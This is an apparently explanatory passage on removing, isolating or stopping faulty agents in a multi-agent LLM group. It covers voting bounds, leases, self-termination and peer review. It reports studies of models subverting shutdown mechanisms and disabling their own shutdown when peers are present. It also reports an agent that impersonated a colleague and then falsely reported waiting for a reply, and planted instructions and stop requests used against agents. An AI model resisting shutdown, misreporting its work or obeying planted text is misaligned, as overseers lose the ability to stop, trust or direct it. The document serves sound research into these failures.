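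Adding more voters of the same kind doesn't help much either. If the correlation between voters is *ρ*, the share of wrong votes among *n* voters varies as much as it would among

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Six voters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent voters by this measure, and even a thousand would be worth less than two.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing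 for those links. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

These figures can't be used directly in the table, because two voters who are both wrong in a yes-or-no vote always give the same answer. The table depends on how often they are wrong about the same case. Still, models that choose the same wrong answer so often probably go wrong for similar reasons. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier. If accuracy and shared errors have kept rising together, current models may share even more mistakes, though only tests on removal votes could show by how much.

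Shared errors can also protect a harmful agent. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. A peer that runs on G's model may therefore overlook the mistakes G tends to make.

### What counts as one vote

Giving every agent one vote overstates how much independent judgement a group of copies has. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which a panel of LLM validators approves or rejects changes to cloud infrastructure. As a precaution, the system assumes that validators sharing a model make highly, or even fully, correlated errors unless there is better evidence. If the errors were assumed to be fully correlated, seven copies of a model would have one vote between them.

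That is too strict for some mistakes, because the copies have different contexts. If B makes a mistake because its version of the code is outdated, C won't share that mistake if its own version is current. But if their model tends to read any deletion of tests as sabotage, B and C will both make that mistake. A sensible rule would count their observations separately but treat their interpretation as close to a single vote. B, C and D could each report whether the payments module works on their own machine, and someone who doesn't share their model could decide whether the reports justify removing G.

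The company could also require that votes for removal come from agents on at least two different models. Suppose A to D run on one model, E and F on a second, and G on a third. A to D could then no longer remove an agent by themselves because of an error they share. But the rule gives the less common models more power. If F were harmful and both E and G voted to keep it, four correct votes from A to D would not be enough to remove it.

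### Systems that discount answers

Several research systems limit the influence of bad LLM agents without removing them. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested a method called Self-Anchored Consensus, mostly on groups of seven. In the main tests, four agents ran on a strong model and two on a weak one, while the seventh was an adversary that gave poor answers and claimed full confidence in them. The agents first answered a question separately, then went through six rounds in which each agent:

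1. sent its current answer to its neighbours;
2. used its own model to score the answers it received;
3. dropped up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, if they scored below its own;
4. revised its answer using the rest.

An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relied on each agent's self-reported confidence, so an adversary could gain influence by claiming to be certain. On 100 maths problems, the majority of the honest agents ended with the right answer 78–79% of the time under Self-Anchored Consensus, compared with 38–49% under CP-WBFT.

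Another test used harder problems, with four honest copies of GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries. The honest agents' majority was right 93% of the time with the new method and 10% with the old one. But the four honest agents were each 100% accurate before they exchanged any messages, so in this test they would have done better to ignore all messages.

Three adversaries out of seven is more than the 3*f* + 1 bound allows, but the method guarantees something weaker than agreement. Every answer an agent keeps will score at least as well, by that agent's own judgement, as the worst answer from a reliable agent. The agents can still end with different answers. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may drop correct answers and stay wrong. They tested only one kind of adversary, and none of the tasks involved tools.

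*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents answer a question and others score every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Unlike an average, this point moves only a limited distance, however extreme one evaluator's score is. In one example with eight honest evaluators, an honest agent's answer still won with six lying evaluators, but a dishonest agent's answer won with seven.

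DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 questions, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote. The two voting figures are based on an assumption that each system would accept an answer of a certain rank. Neither system was actually run, so the comparison is weak evidence about actual votes.

Both methods discount answers but keep every agent in the group. In Self-Anchored Consensus, agents score one another again each round, so an agent whose answer everyone dropped can still influence the next round. DecentLLMs keeps a record of the scores, which operators could later use to change who belongs to the group. Discounting limits the damage from a mistake, because the group loses one good answer but no voters. However, it works only if a bad agent does its harm through what it tells the others. G could still overwrite the payments module even if A to F ignored all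 its messages.

### Whether the classical bounds still apply

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees are for deterministic procedures, and that it is unclear how far they apply to LLM agents, whose decisions are partly random. Experiments show that such agents can fail to agree even when agreement is possible under the bound.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked 15 honest agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while two adversaries tried to prevent agreement. Two adversaries among 17 agents is well within the bound, yet the honest agents agreed in eight of ten trials at the model's least random setting, one of ten at a middle setting, and none at the most random. Even without adversaries, they failed in one to three of ten trials.

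*Can AI Agents Agree?* reports that a single adversary was enough to make agreement collapse in a similar task. Most failures happened because the agents never reached a decision, and few because an adversary steered them to a value of its choice. Both experiments used small models, much weaker than those a company would now use to maintain software, so stronger models may fail at different rates.

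The results are consistent with the bound, which states that a suitable procedure exists but doesn't guarantee that a group will follow it. Anand and Pappas added such a procedure by having software discard the highest and lowest numbers before each agent saw the rest. Agreement rose to about 100% and stayed there when the software assumed more adversaries than there were. However, their adversaries always pushed towards the extremes, and one that proposed plausible numbers could get past the filter. The method also doesn't suit a choice between "remove" and "keep", which has no extreme values to discard.

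For removal votes, software can enforce the part of the classical argument that concerns overlapping quorums, because any two quorums of five in a group of seven overlap, however randomly their members decide. If each harness refuses to sign two conflicting lists, and no more than two harnesses are compromised, the group can't approve both lists. The weak point is the assumed limit on bad voters. If all seven voters are copies of one model and a planted message misleads every copy, they all exceed that limit together, and the group may approve a wrongful removal.

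Using different models restores some of the protection. He and Yu measured how often each method approved unsafe changes in 400 invented scenarios. An agent that checked its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, a panel of copies of one model 21.0%, and a panel with different models and roles 0.3%. The one-model panel used a small, fast model, which may explain part of the gap. Roles also mattered, since the mixed panel approved 14.8% when all its members had the same generic role instead of specialist ones such as security or backups.

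He and Yu then simulated what would happen if the mixed panel's errors became more correlated. Unsafe approvals rose to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at full correlation. The benefit therefore depends on how independent the models are, and the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee much independence. Different models can also err together because they read the same planted text. He and Yu point out that validators have to read a proposal to judge it, so an attacker can hide instructions for them inside it.

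Evidence from outside the models can help even if all the voters share one. Suppose six fully correlated voters wrongly condemn a healthy agent 10% of the time. The company also requires the agent's work to fail a set of tests on a machine that no agent can change. If the tests wrongly fail healthy work 5% of the time, independently of the voters' errors, the risk of a wrongful removal falls to

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

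No voting threshold could achieve that with these voters. But the group would keep a harmful agent if either the voters or the tests missed it. If the voters miss 10% of harmful agents and the tests miss 20%, again independently, the group keeps 28% of harmful agents. The company could reduce the damage by suspending an agent's write access as soon as the tests fail, and requiring both failed tests and a vote only for eviction.

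## Self-termination

Votes, proofs and tests all rely on someone other than the suspected agent, but an agent can also stop itself in three ways. A built-in condition, such as a time limit, may stop it whether or not it agrees. The agent may give up its own place in the group in order to accuse a peer. Or it may choose to stop because it doubts its own work or someone has asked it to.

### Built-in halts

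*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts itself after any internal failure, before the failure has a visible effect. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider) adds that other processors can detect the halt, and that part of the halted processor's storage stays intact and readable, so they can take over its work. If all seven agents were fail-stop, every fault would look like a crash that the others could detect with certainty, and they would have no need to vote on whether an agent was lying or doing bad work.

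Real processors can only approximate this. One method runs the same program on two processors and halts both as soon as their outputs differ, so it misses a fault only if both go wrong in the same way. This works badly for LLM agents because even copies that are working properly rarely produce identical text. And if both copies of G took the order to speed up the tests as permission to delete them, they would agree and neither would be halted. A harness can halt G under narrower conditions, such as when it exceeds a spending limit or tries to delete a test, but someone has to think of each condition beforehand.

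A watchdog timer restarts a machine or switches it off if a program hangs, which is a common failure. The timer usually runs on separate hardware and counts down to zero unless the program keeps resetting it. The computer scientists Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey have proposed the same idea for software agents. They call it apoptotic computing, after apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. Their agents self-destruct unless they regularly receive a signal to stay alive.

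### How a lease stops an unreachable agent

A lease is a permission that lapses unless its holder renews it in time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed this for machines that keep local copies of shared files. *Lease*, a guide to the technique, explains that it is used more widely so that a member that crashes or loses its connection does not keep its access indefinitely.

Suppose E needs a 60-second lease to write to the payments database, and a lease service on another machine grants and renews it.

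| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The lease service grants E a lease until 10:01:00. |
| 10:00:40 | E renews the lease until 10:01:40. |
| 10:00:50 | The connection between E and the lease service fails. E can still reach the database. |
| 10:01:20 | E tries to renew and gets no answer. |
| 10:01:40 | The lease lapses, and E's harness stops writing. |
| 10:01:42 | After a margin of two seconds, the lease service grants the lease to F. |

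Nobody had to reach E or find out whether it had crashed. A supervisor can stop an agent in the same way, by telling the lease service not to renew. If agents renew 60-second leases every 40 seconds, each has between 20 and 60 seconds left at any moment, so the supervisor waits an average of 40 seconds for an agent to stop. Shorter leases reduce the wait but make the agents more dependent on the lease service. With 60-second leases, a one-minute outage of that service stops all seven agents.

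The two-second margin allows for differences between clocks. If E's clock runs 1% slow, E takes 60.6 seconds to count to 60 and stops slightly late. Two seconds is enough for a clock that runs up to about 3% slow, but no margin is safe unless there is a limit to how slow the clock can run. A lease that ends at a set time of day also needs clocks that agree with each other, and Liskov points out that synchronisation achieves this only with very high probability.

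E's harness might also check its lease at 10:01:39 and then freeze for 30 seconds. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes how a program paused this way can resume without noticing that its lease has expired. E would then write to the database at 10:02:09, 27 seconds after F started using it. The developers of etcd, a service that grants leases, therefore recommend a form of fencing in which the shared resource checks every request. Each new lease has a higher number than the last, and the database rejects any request whose number is lower than one it has already seen.

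These numbers protect F's work from E, but they don't help if the company wants to stop G without replacing it. The database would never receive a higher number, so it would continue to accept G's requests. The database must also check the expiry time itself or get confirmation from the lease service that G's lease has ended. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee excludes Byzantine failures, so the company can't assume that G's own harness will enforce the deadline.

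G could also renew its lease on time all morning. A lease stops a badly behaved agent only if someone can refuse to renew it because of the agent's work. *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) proposes such a rule for sensor networks, called reelection. In each period, a device must assemble an access token from pieces held by its neighbours. A neighbour that distrusts the device deletes the pieces it holds for that device, either for all future periods or for a few.

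In the seven-agent group, each agent might need pieces from four of the other six every hour. Three refusals would then remove an agent, just as three votes would under a threshold of three. But an agent that is too busy to respond helps the accused in a removal vote, whereas in a reelection it counts against the agent that needs its approval. If F and G withheld their pieces from E, one busy peer would be enough to remove E.

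### Accusing a peer at the cost of one's own place

Clulow and Moore, in *Suicide for the Common Good*, proposed that any single member should be able to remove another, provided that it leaves as well. If B caught G misbehaving, the procedure would be:

1. B sends everyone a signed note that names both B and G.
2. The other agents check B's signature.
3. They add B and G to a blacklist and delete any keys they share with either.

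B's sacrifice makes its accusation more convincing and limits abuse. Since each member can accuse only once, *f* malicious members can remove at most *f* healthy ones, whereas under a voting rule, colluders who reach the threshold may be able to remove everybody. Self-termination is also fast, and it needs only one witness, so G can't escape by misbehaving in front of only a few.

If F and G are the malicious members of the seven-agent group, the worst they can do is remove two honest agents and themselves, leaving three honest agents and no malicious ones. The safety margin from the voting rules, *n* − (3*f* + 1), increases by one with each accusation between a malicious agent and an honest one, because the accusation removes both agents, whichever of them made it.

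Honest mistakes are much more harmful. If B wrongly accuses C, the group loses two honest agents and keeps both liars. The margin falls from zero to −2, and the voting guarantee fails. Such mistakes could be frequent, because a single accuser can remove an agent. In the earlier example with six honest voters, a one-vote rule removed a healthy agent in 47% of cases. The prospect of being shut down themselves would have to make agents much more careful than those voters were.

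It should also change when an accusation is worthwhile. As before, let *p* be the probability that G is harmful, *K* the cost of keeping a harmful agent and *R* the cost of removing a healthy one. An accusation now always costs the group a healthy accuser as well, so its expected cost is *R* + (1 − *p*)*R*. That is less than the expected cost of keeping G, *pK*, when

*p* > 2*R* / (*R* + *K*).

If a harmful agent does nine times as much damage as the loss of a healthy one, the threshold rises from one in ten to one in five. If a harmful agent does no more damage than the loss of a healthy one, an accusation is not worthwhile even if B is certain.

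Clulow and Moore set a similar condition. An attacker must gain less from removing an innocent member than from keeping a malicious one in the group. This requires members of similar value, or an attacker could sacrifice a less valuable member to remove a more valuable one. For example, G might have a minor sub-agent accuse A, the only agent that understands the refund system. Honest members must also put the group's interest above their own, which is reasonable when one company owns them all, and they should rarely accuse each other. Clulow and Moore consider the method inappropriate where conclusive proof exists, because an accusation can then be believed without sacrificing a member.

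Several honest agents might accuse the same attacker at once, and the group would then lose every accuser. An attacker could provoke this deliberately by misbehaving in full view. Moore and colleagues have each accuser wait for a random time and withdraw if another accusation appears first. If two accusations still overlap, only the earlier one counts. This fails when the network is split, because the attacker could provoke one accusation in each part. Moore and colleagues suggest reinstating the extra accusers once the parts reconnect.

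### When agents are cheap to copy

Self-termination does little to deter false accusations if the accuser can easily come back. Clulow and Moore assume that other mechanisms prevent attackers from copying members or inventing identities. Capturing a sensor takes effort, but anyone with the right access can start another LLM agent in seconds. If F could rejoin under a new name after every accusation, it could remove one healthy agent per name and would need only five names to remove A, B, C, D and E.

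Copying also makes honest accusations less convincing, because B gives up almost nothing if the platform restarts it with the same model, instructions and saved context. Restarting G in the same way leaves the accusation with little effect. An agent that doesn't mind losing its place is a smaller problem. It may accuse too readily, but it can remove only one peer if it can't return.

The company could make an accuser give up its place in the group instead of terminating its process. After B accuses G, both places would stay empty until an engineer had reviewed the case, and B could return if it was right. This would still limit abuse as long as only engineers could fill a place. But people outside the group would then make part of the decision, and the group would be two agents short until an engineer had time to review the case.

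### Quitting when in doubt

An agent can choose to stop without anyone having to accuse it. If a customer asks for a refund and E finds two accounts under the same name, E can stop and ask which one is right. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions make agents stop and ask more often. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts and door locks, and the user's request always left out something important. In one version, the prompt required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

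Another model scored each run from 0 to 3. On average, the instruction raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Telling agents merely that they were allowed to quit raised safety by 0.17. Models differed widely:

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety without the instruction | Safety with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 |
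| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks that they would have handled badly. But all the tasks were chosen for their risks, so the results don't show how often the same instruction would interrupt routine work. The instruction also works only if the agent notices a reason for doubt. E would have one because it has two accounts in front of it, but G may be confident that it is doing a useful clean-up.

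### Resistance to shutdown

If G doesn't stop by itself, the engineers can ask it to. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested how models respond when shutdown would interrupt their work. In more than 100,000 trials, thirteen models had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, they were told that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some subverted the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

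*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the rates at which models resisted shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Making clear that this applied even during a task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when an instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

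Models were also more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the legal side of interrupting AI agents, points out that a developer would naturally put a duty to allow shutdown there. Across all the variations, the highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction was 97%.

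These rates don't show that the models wanted to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, studied a similar set-up at Google DeepMind and concluded that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had to finish the problems but also allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 7% of 1,000 runs when the prompt gave no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when it said to allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, the model complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace it. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs. All three models also complied if the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

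In the discussion below the write-up, one critic replied that ambiguity doesn't make the behaviour harmless. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its task has inferred that staying on is useful, which is true of almost any task. Clear instructions may override that reasoning in one case, but developers can't write an instruction for every case. A defender answered that a goal from the prompt is much easier to control than one that persists across tasks. But the engineers need to stop G whichever kind of goal it has. The results suggest they should state the priority of shutdown clearly and test the exact wording, since small changes to it had large effects.

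Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that in March 2026 a Google DeepMind team attributed earlier findings of blackmail and similar efforts to avoid shutdown largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. The team found that the risk fell to almost nothing without such language, and noted that companies almost never write prompts like that.

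The presence of other agents may also matter. Kahn also describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which the prompts did not stress the goal. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs on average when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it didn't. A model that accepts shutdown when tested alone may behave differently as one of seven agents.

### Newer models and ordinary work

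*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven newer models on more realistic work by inserting a request to stop into recorded software sessions and letting the model respond. The recordings came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real conversations between developers and coding agents. The models could check a signature to find out whether the request came from their operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer conversations.

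The results varied by model and depended heavily on the signature check. In a separate test without the check, Biyani and colleagues also planted false requests in files and query results that the agents read during their work. On Terminal-Bench the figures were:

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
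| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, an agent may be right to ignore a request, since anyone could have written it. Most of the agents that didn't comply carried on with the task without refusing, so a supervisor that waited for an explicit "no" would miss them.

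An agent can still have reasons to continue after the signature check. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave priority to the task or to submitting work that was nearly finished. Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was running out and ordered to stop, but it treated the warning as a reason to hurry. The harness should therefore enforce a spending limit itself instead of only telling the agent about it.

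When they could check the signature, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of trials in each of the three settings. These rates describe agents doing normal work, and a supervisor can expect agents like these to obey a request in those circumstances. But the engineers want to stop G because its judgement seems to have failed, and G would use that same judgement to decide whether to obey. If 90 of every 100 faulty agents detect a problem and stop, the ten that continue are the ones that failed to detect the problem or disregarded it. Voluntary stopping helps when an agent is honestly unsure of its own judgement, but the company can't rely on it for the agent that most needs stopping.

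An agent can also prevent a shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their test. G's assurances about a clean-up could prevent a request in this way, whether or not G intends it.

*The Law of Stop* notes that a model's resistance has no effect until the surrounding program carries out the model's output. If the platform can end the loop in G's harness and block G's access to the database, G's refusal will not prevent the shutdown. G could prevent the shutdown if it required approval from G's model, or if G had enough access to interfere with the platform.

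### Agents talked into stopping

Other people and agents can also exploit an agent's willingness to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request, but it obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 obeyed only one of the planted requests but ignored 23% of real ones when it couldn't check them. An agent can't tell from text alone which requests are genuine, so avoiding one error tends to increase the other.

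*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes tests in which people manipulated agents on a shared chat server. One agent, Ash, had published researchers' names without their consent. When one researcher complained and rejected each remedy, Ash removed the names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and refused to help other users. It dropped its agreement to leave as soon as its owner told it to stay. In another test, the agent recognised someone posing as its owner in the original channel. When the same impostor opened a new private channel, the agent accepted an order to shut down and deleted its stored memory.

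F could use this weakness to remove E without holding a vote, faking an identity or losing anything itself. If F convinced E that E's refunds were harming customers, the record would show only that E had chosen to stop. Limits on votes and accusations wouldn't apply, because formally nobody had removed E.

A signature check would protect E from forged orders, but not from arguments that make it doubt its own work. The harness could therefore treat every decision to quit as a request for isolation, pausing E and showing an engineer the messages it had received before it decided to quit. An agent with honest doubts could still stop at once, and one that F had misled could return. If the group still counted E as one of its seven members during the pause, persuading E to quit wouldn't lower the number of votes F needed for the next removal.

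An agent also needs a way to carry out a decision to stop. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to block messages or halt itself.

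## Judging a peer by the quality of its output

If an agent doesn't notice its own bad work, someone else has to inspect it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) points out that the standard health checks for cloud services can't distinguish a correct reply from a wrong one. LLM agents are especially prone to gray failures because a model that has misunderstood its task still produces fluent text, and the harness still delivers it on time.

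*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any error signal. Detecting these failures therefore requires judging the content of the output, usually with another LLM, which can also be wrong. The paper also reports that LLM judges may disagree about what went wrong even when they are given the correct answer.

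A monitor can instead look for signs of doubt. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) measured how uncertain a model was about its next action and restarted the conversation when failure seemed likely. This raised success by up to 17.4% in a detective game and 20% in a resource-sharing game, without removing any agent. Like an instruction to quit when in doubt, this method wouldn't catch a confident agent such as G.

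### How MeshHeal reviews and isolates agents

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents review one another's work without a supervisor. The paper defines a gray failure as a lasting drop in an agent's ability compared with its normal level. A single wrong answer doesn't count, because healthy agents make mistakes too. The cause might be a change of model, a corrupted context, stale memory or a broken tool.

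The system has to protect the current task before it has enough evidence to judge the agent. It therefore reviews every output before anyone uses it. For an output from E, the steps are:

1. A peer with the same ability scores the output from 0 to 1 in three separate calls, and the system takes the median.
2. If the median is 0.40 or lower, two peers form a committee. They score the output separately, read each other's reasons and score it again. The average of their new scores is final. A committee also meets if the three original scores conflict sharply, which in practice means one near 0 and two near 1.
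3. If the final score is 0.40 or lower, the two reviewers each write a correction, and one reviewer combines them into a replacement.
4. The task continues with the replacement, but the low score stays on E's record.

The record then determines how much work E receives. For each output, the system subtracts E's score from the average recent score of normal peers on the same type of task. It averages E's last eight shortfalls to get *x*, and compares the result with the variation among normal peers:

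*z* = (*x* − *m*) / max(*m* − *p*, 0.10),

where *m* is the median of the normal peers' own average shortfalls and *p* is their 25th percentile. If *m* is 0 and the peers vary little, an average shortfall of 0.15 gives a *z* of 1.5, and one of 0.25 gives 2.5.

| State | Condition | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | *z* below 1.2 | Works and reviews others |
| Watched | *z* of 1.2 or more | Works, but a committee reviews every output; can't review others |
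| Isolated | *z* of 2 or more twice in a row | Receives no ordinary work, but still passes on messages |

The state doesn't change until the agent has at least three comparable scores.

An isolated agent produces no new work, so the system could not detect its recovery. Chen and colleagues solve this with probes. After ten tasks, a neighbour can send the isolated agent a real task, and a committee reviews the result. If *z* falls below 2, the agent becomes watched, and a later value below 1.2 returns it to normal.

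### How well MeshHeal worked

Chen and colleagues tested six agents on reasoning, maths and general-knowledge questions. They degraded two of the agents by replacing their model of about 120 billion parameters with one of about a billion. The degraded agents still answered in the correct format.

MeshHeal was compared with five other systems. Symphony makes three plans in parallel and takes a vote. Self-Anchored Consensus filters answers within each task, while RAPS and AgentNet send less work to agents with poor records. AutoGen passes every task through a manager, which in this comparison was one of the degraded agents.

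| System | Accuracy with two degraded agents | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | 42.4% | 15,000 |

AutoGen had scored 78.7% before the fault, so its result shows how much damage a gray failure in a supervisor can do. MeshHeal's lead over Symphony is less secure. It shrank to 0.6 points (81.2% against 80.6%) when agents failed and recovered at different times, and with another pair of models Symphony was slightly ahead, at 78.6% against 78.2%. The token saving was more consistent, at roughly half in each of these tests.

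In the test with recoveries, MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to isolate one degraded agent and 12.4 to isolate the other, with a range of 2 to 22. In all five runs, both agents stayed isolated until Chen and colleagues restored the agents' original model. The agents then needed about 45 more tasks to return to normal. The long gaps between probes and the old low scores still in the average both contribute to this delay.

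The appendices compare MeshHeal's rule with a fixed threshold and with CUSUM, which adds up small shortfalls over time. Both alternatives use only an agent's own scores. Each test had two degraded agents and four healthy ones.

| Rule | Healthy agents isolated, test A | Degraded agents missed, test A | Healthy agents isolated, test B | Degraded agents missed, test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
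| CUSUM | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Comparison with peers | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

Comparing agents with their peers led to no mistakes, but the sample included only eight healthy agents. Even if the rule isolated 20% of healthy agents, it would isolate none of the eight in about one such experiment in six.

Reviews of single outputs were less reliable. After any committee review, the system flagged 88% of outputs from degraded agents and 4.4% of those from healthy ones. Some of the flags on healthy agents may have been correct, since these agents sometimes give wrong answers. When reviewers replaced final answers, they corrected 15 of 32 wrong ones and made one of 32 right ones wrong.

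The faults were also easy to see. In the initial review, outputs from healthy agents scored 0.89 on average, and those from degraded agents scored 0.08. An agent whose work had become slightly worse would be much harder to identify.

MeshHeal doesn't cover malicious agents, and Chen and colleagues leave other types of failure to future work. Each agent's own controller, the software that manages its contacts with peers, stores the agent's state. A compromised controller could therefore keep reporting that its agent was normal. Lying reviewers could also get a healthy agent isolated.

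Comparison with peers has two further weaknesses. If the provider replaced the model behind all seven agents with a worse one, their scores might fall together, and none would fall short of the others. The rule also needs peers that do the same type of work. G is the only agent trying to speed up the tests, so the system would have nothing to compare it with and would leave it in the normal state. Reviewers could still reject G's changes one at a time, if a peer had the right ability and reviewed each change before it reached the repository.

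### Naming the agent responsible for a failure

Sometimes a group of agents learns of a mistake only when the final result is bad, and has to work backwards to the cause. Researchers call this failure attribution. Its best-known benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs. In each, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned failure into success.

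Failure attribution methods receive separate scores for naming the agent responsible for a failure and naming the step where it went wrong. Naming the agent is the coarser test because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a method can name the right agent but the wrong action. A shutdown decision needs the step too, since without it nobody can check the accusation and the accused agent can't answer it.

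*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) cites poor results from 2025, with 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the faulty step. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with AgentLocate, in which one LLM judge proposes an agent and a step, three evaluators re-examine the run, and their answers are used to train the judge. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, which removes irrelevant details from the log before another method analyzes it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received.

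| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 result | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgentLocate, short runs | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| AgentLocate, long runs | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| DuoTrace with an existing method | 72.3% | 50.0% |

These figures come from different sets of runs, so we can't use them to rank the methods. AgentLocate got its best results with a small model on a few dozen test runs. Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs, many with deliberately inserted faults. BLADE named the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a judge that just read the whole log. Some methods also have help that a peer wouldn't have during live work. In *CoLFA* (2026), for example, the judge receives the correct answer to each Who&When task, while AgentLocate and BLADE work without it.

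Even at 72.3% accuracy, a company that relied on the method would shut down the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time. Xia and colleagues found that judges often wrongly blame agents that verify results or search the web, because earlier mistakes first become visible in those agents' work. These agents also cause many real failures, so a judge can't just rule them out.

Guo and colleagues give an example of distinguishing the agent that introduced an error from any that only repeated it. A program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest apart of the US presidents' birthplaces. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, introducing an error that reached the final answer. Similarly, C might report wrong sales totals because G had broken the payments module, and a judge that looked only at the report would blame C.

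The benchmark's own labels are uncertain too. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) notes that the annotators worked from logs, although a decisive step is defined by what would have happened after a correction. Wang and colleagues also found that 26 of the 58 long runs ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of those 25 failures, the benchmark's label names an agent other than the orchestrator, and removing that agent wouldn't have stopped the filter from blocking the next run.

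*CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes a more cautious method. Where possible, engineers replay the failed case and change the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If they can't isolate the cause, they record it as unknown. This matters for a shutdown because if an agent failed due to a broken tool, its replacement will fail in the same way.

### Evidence that agents left unused

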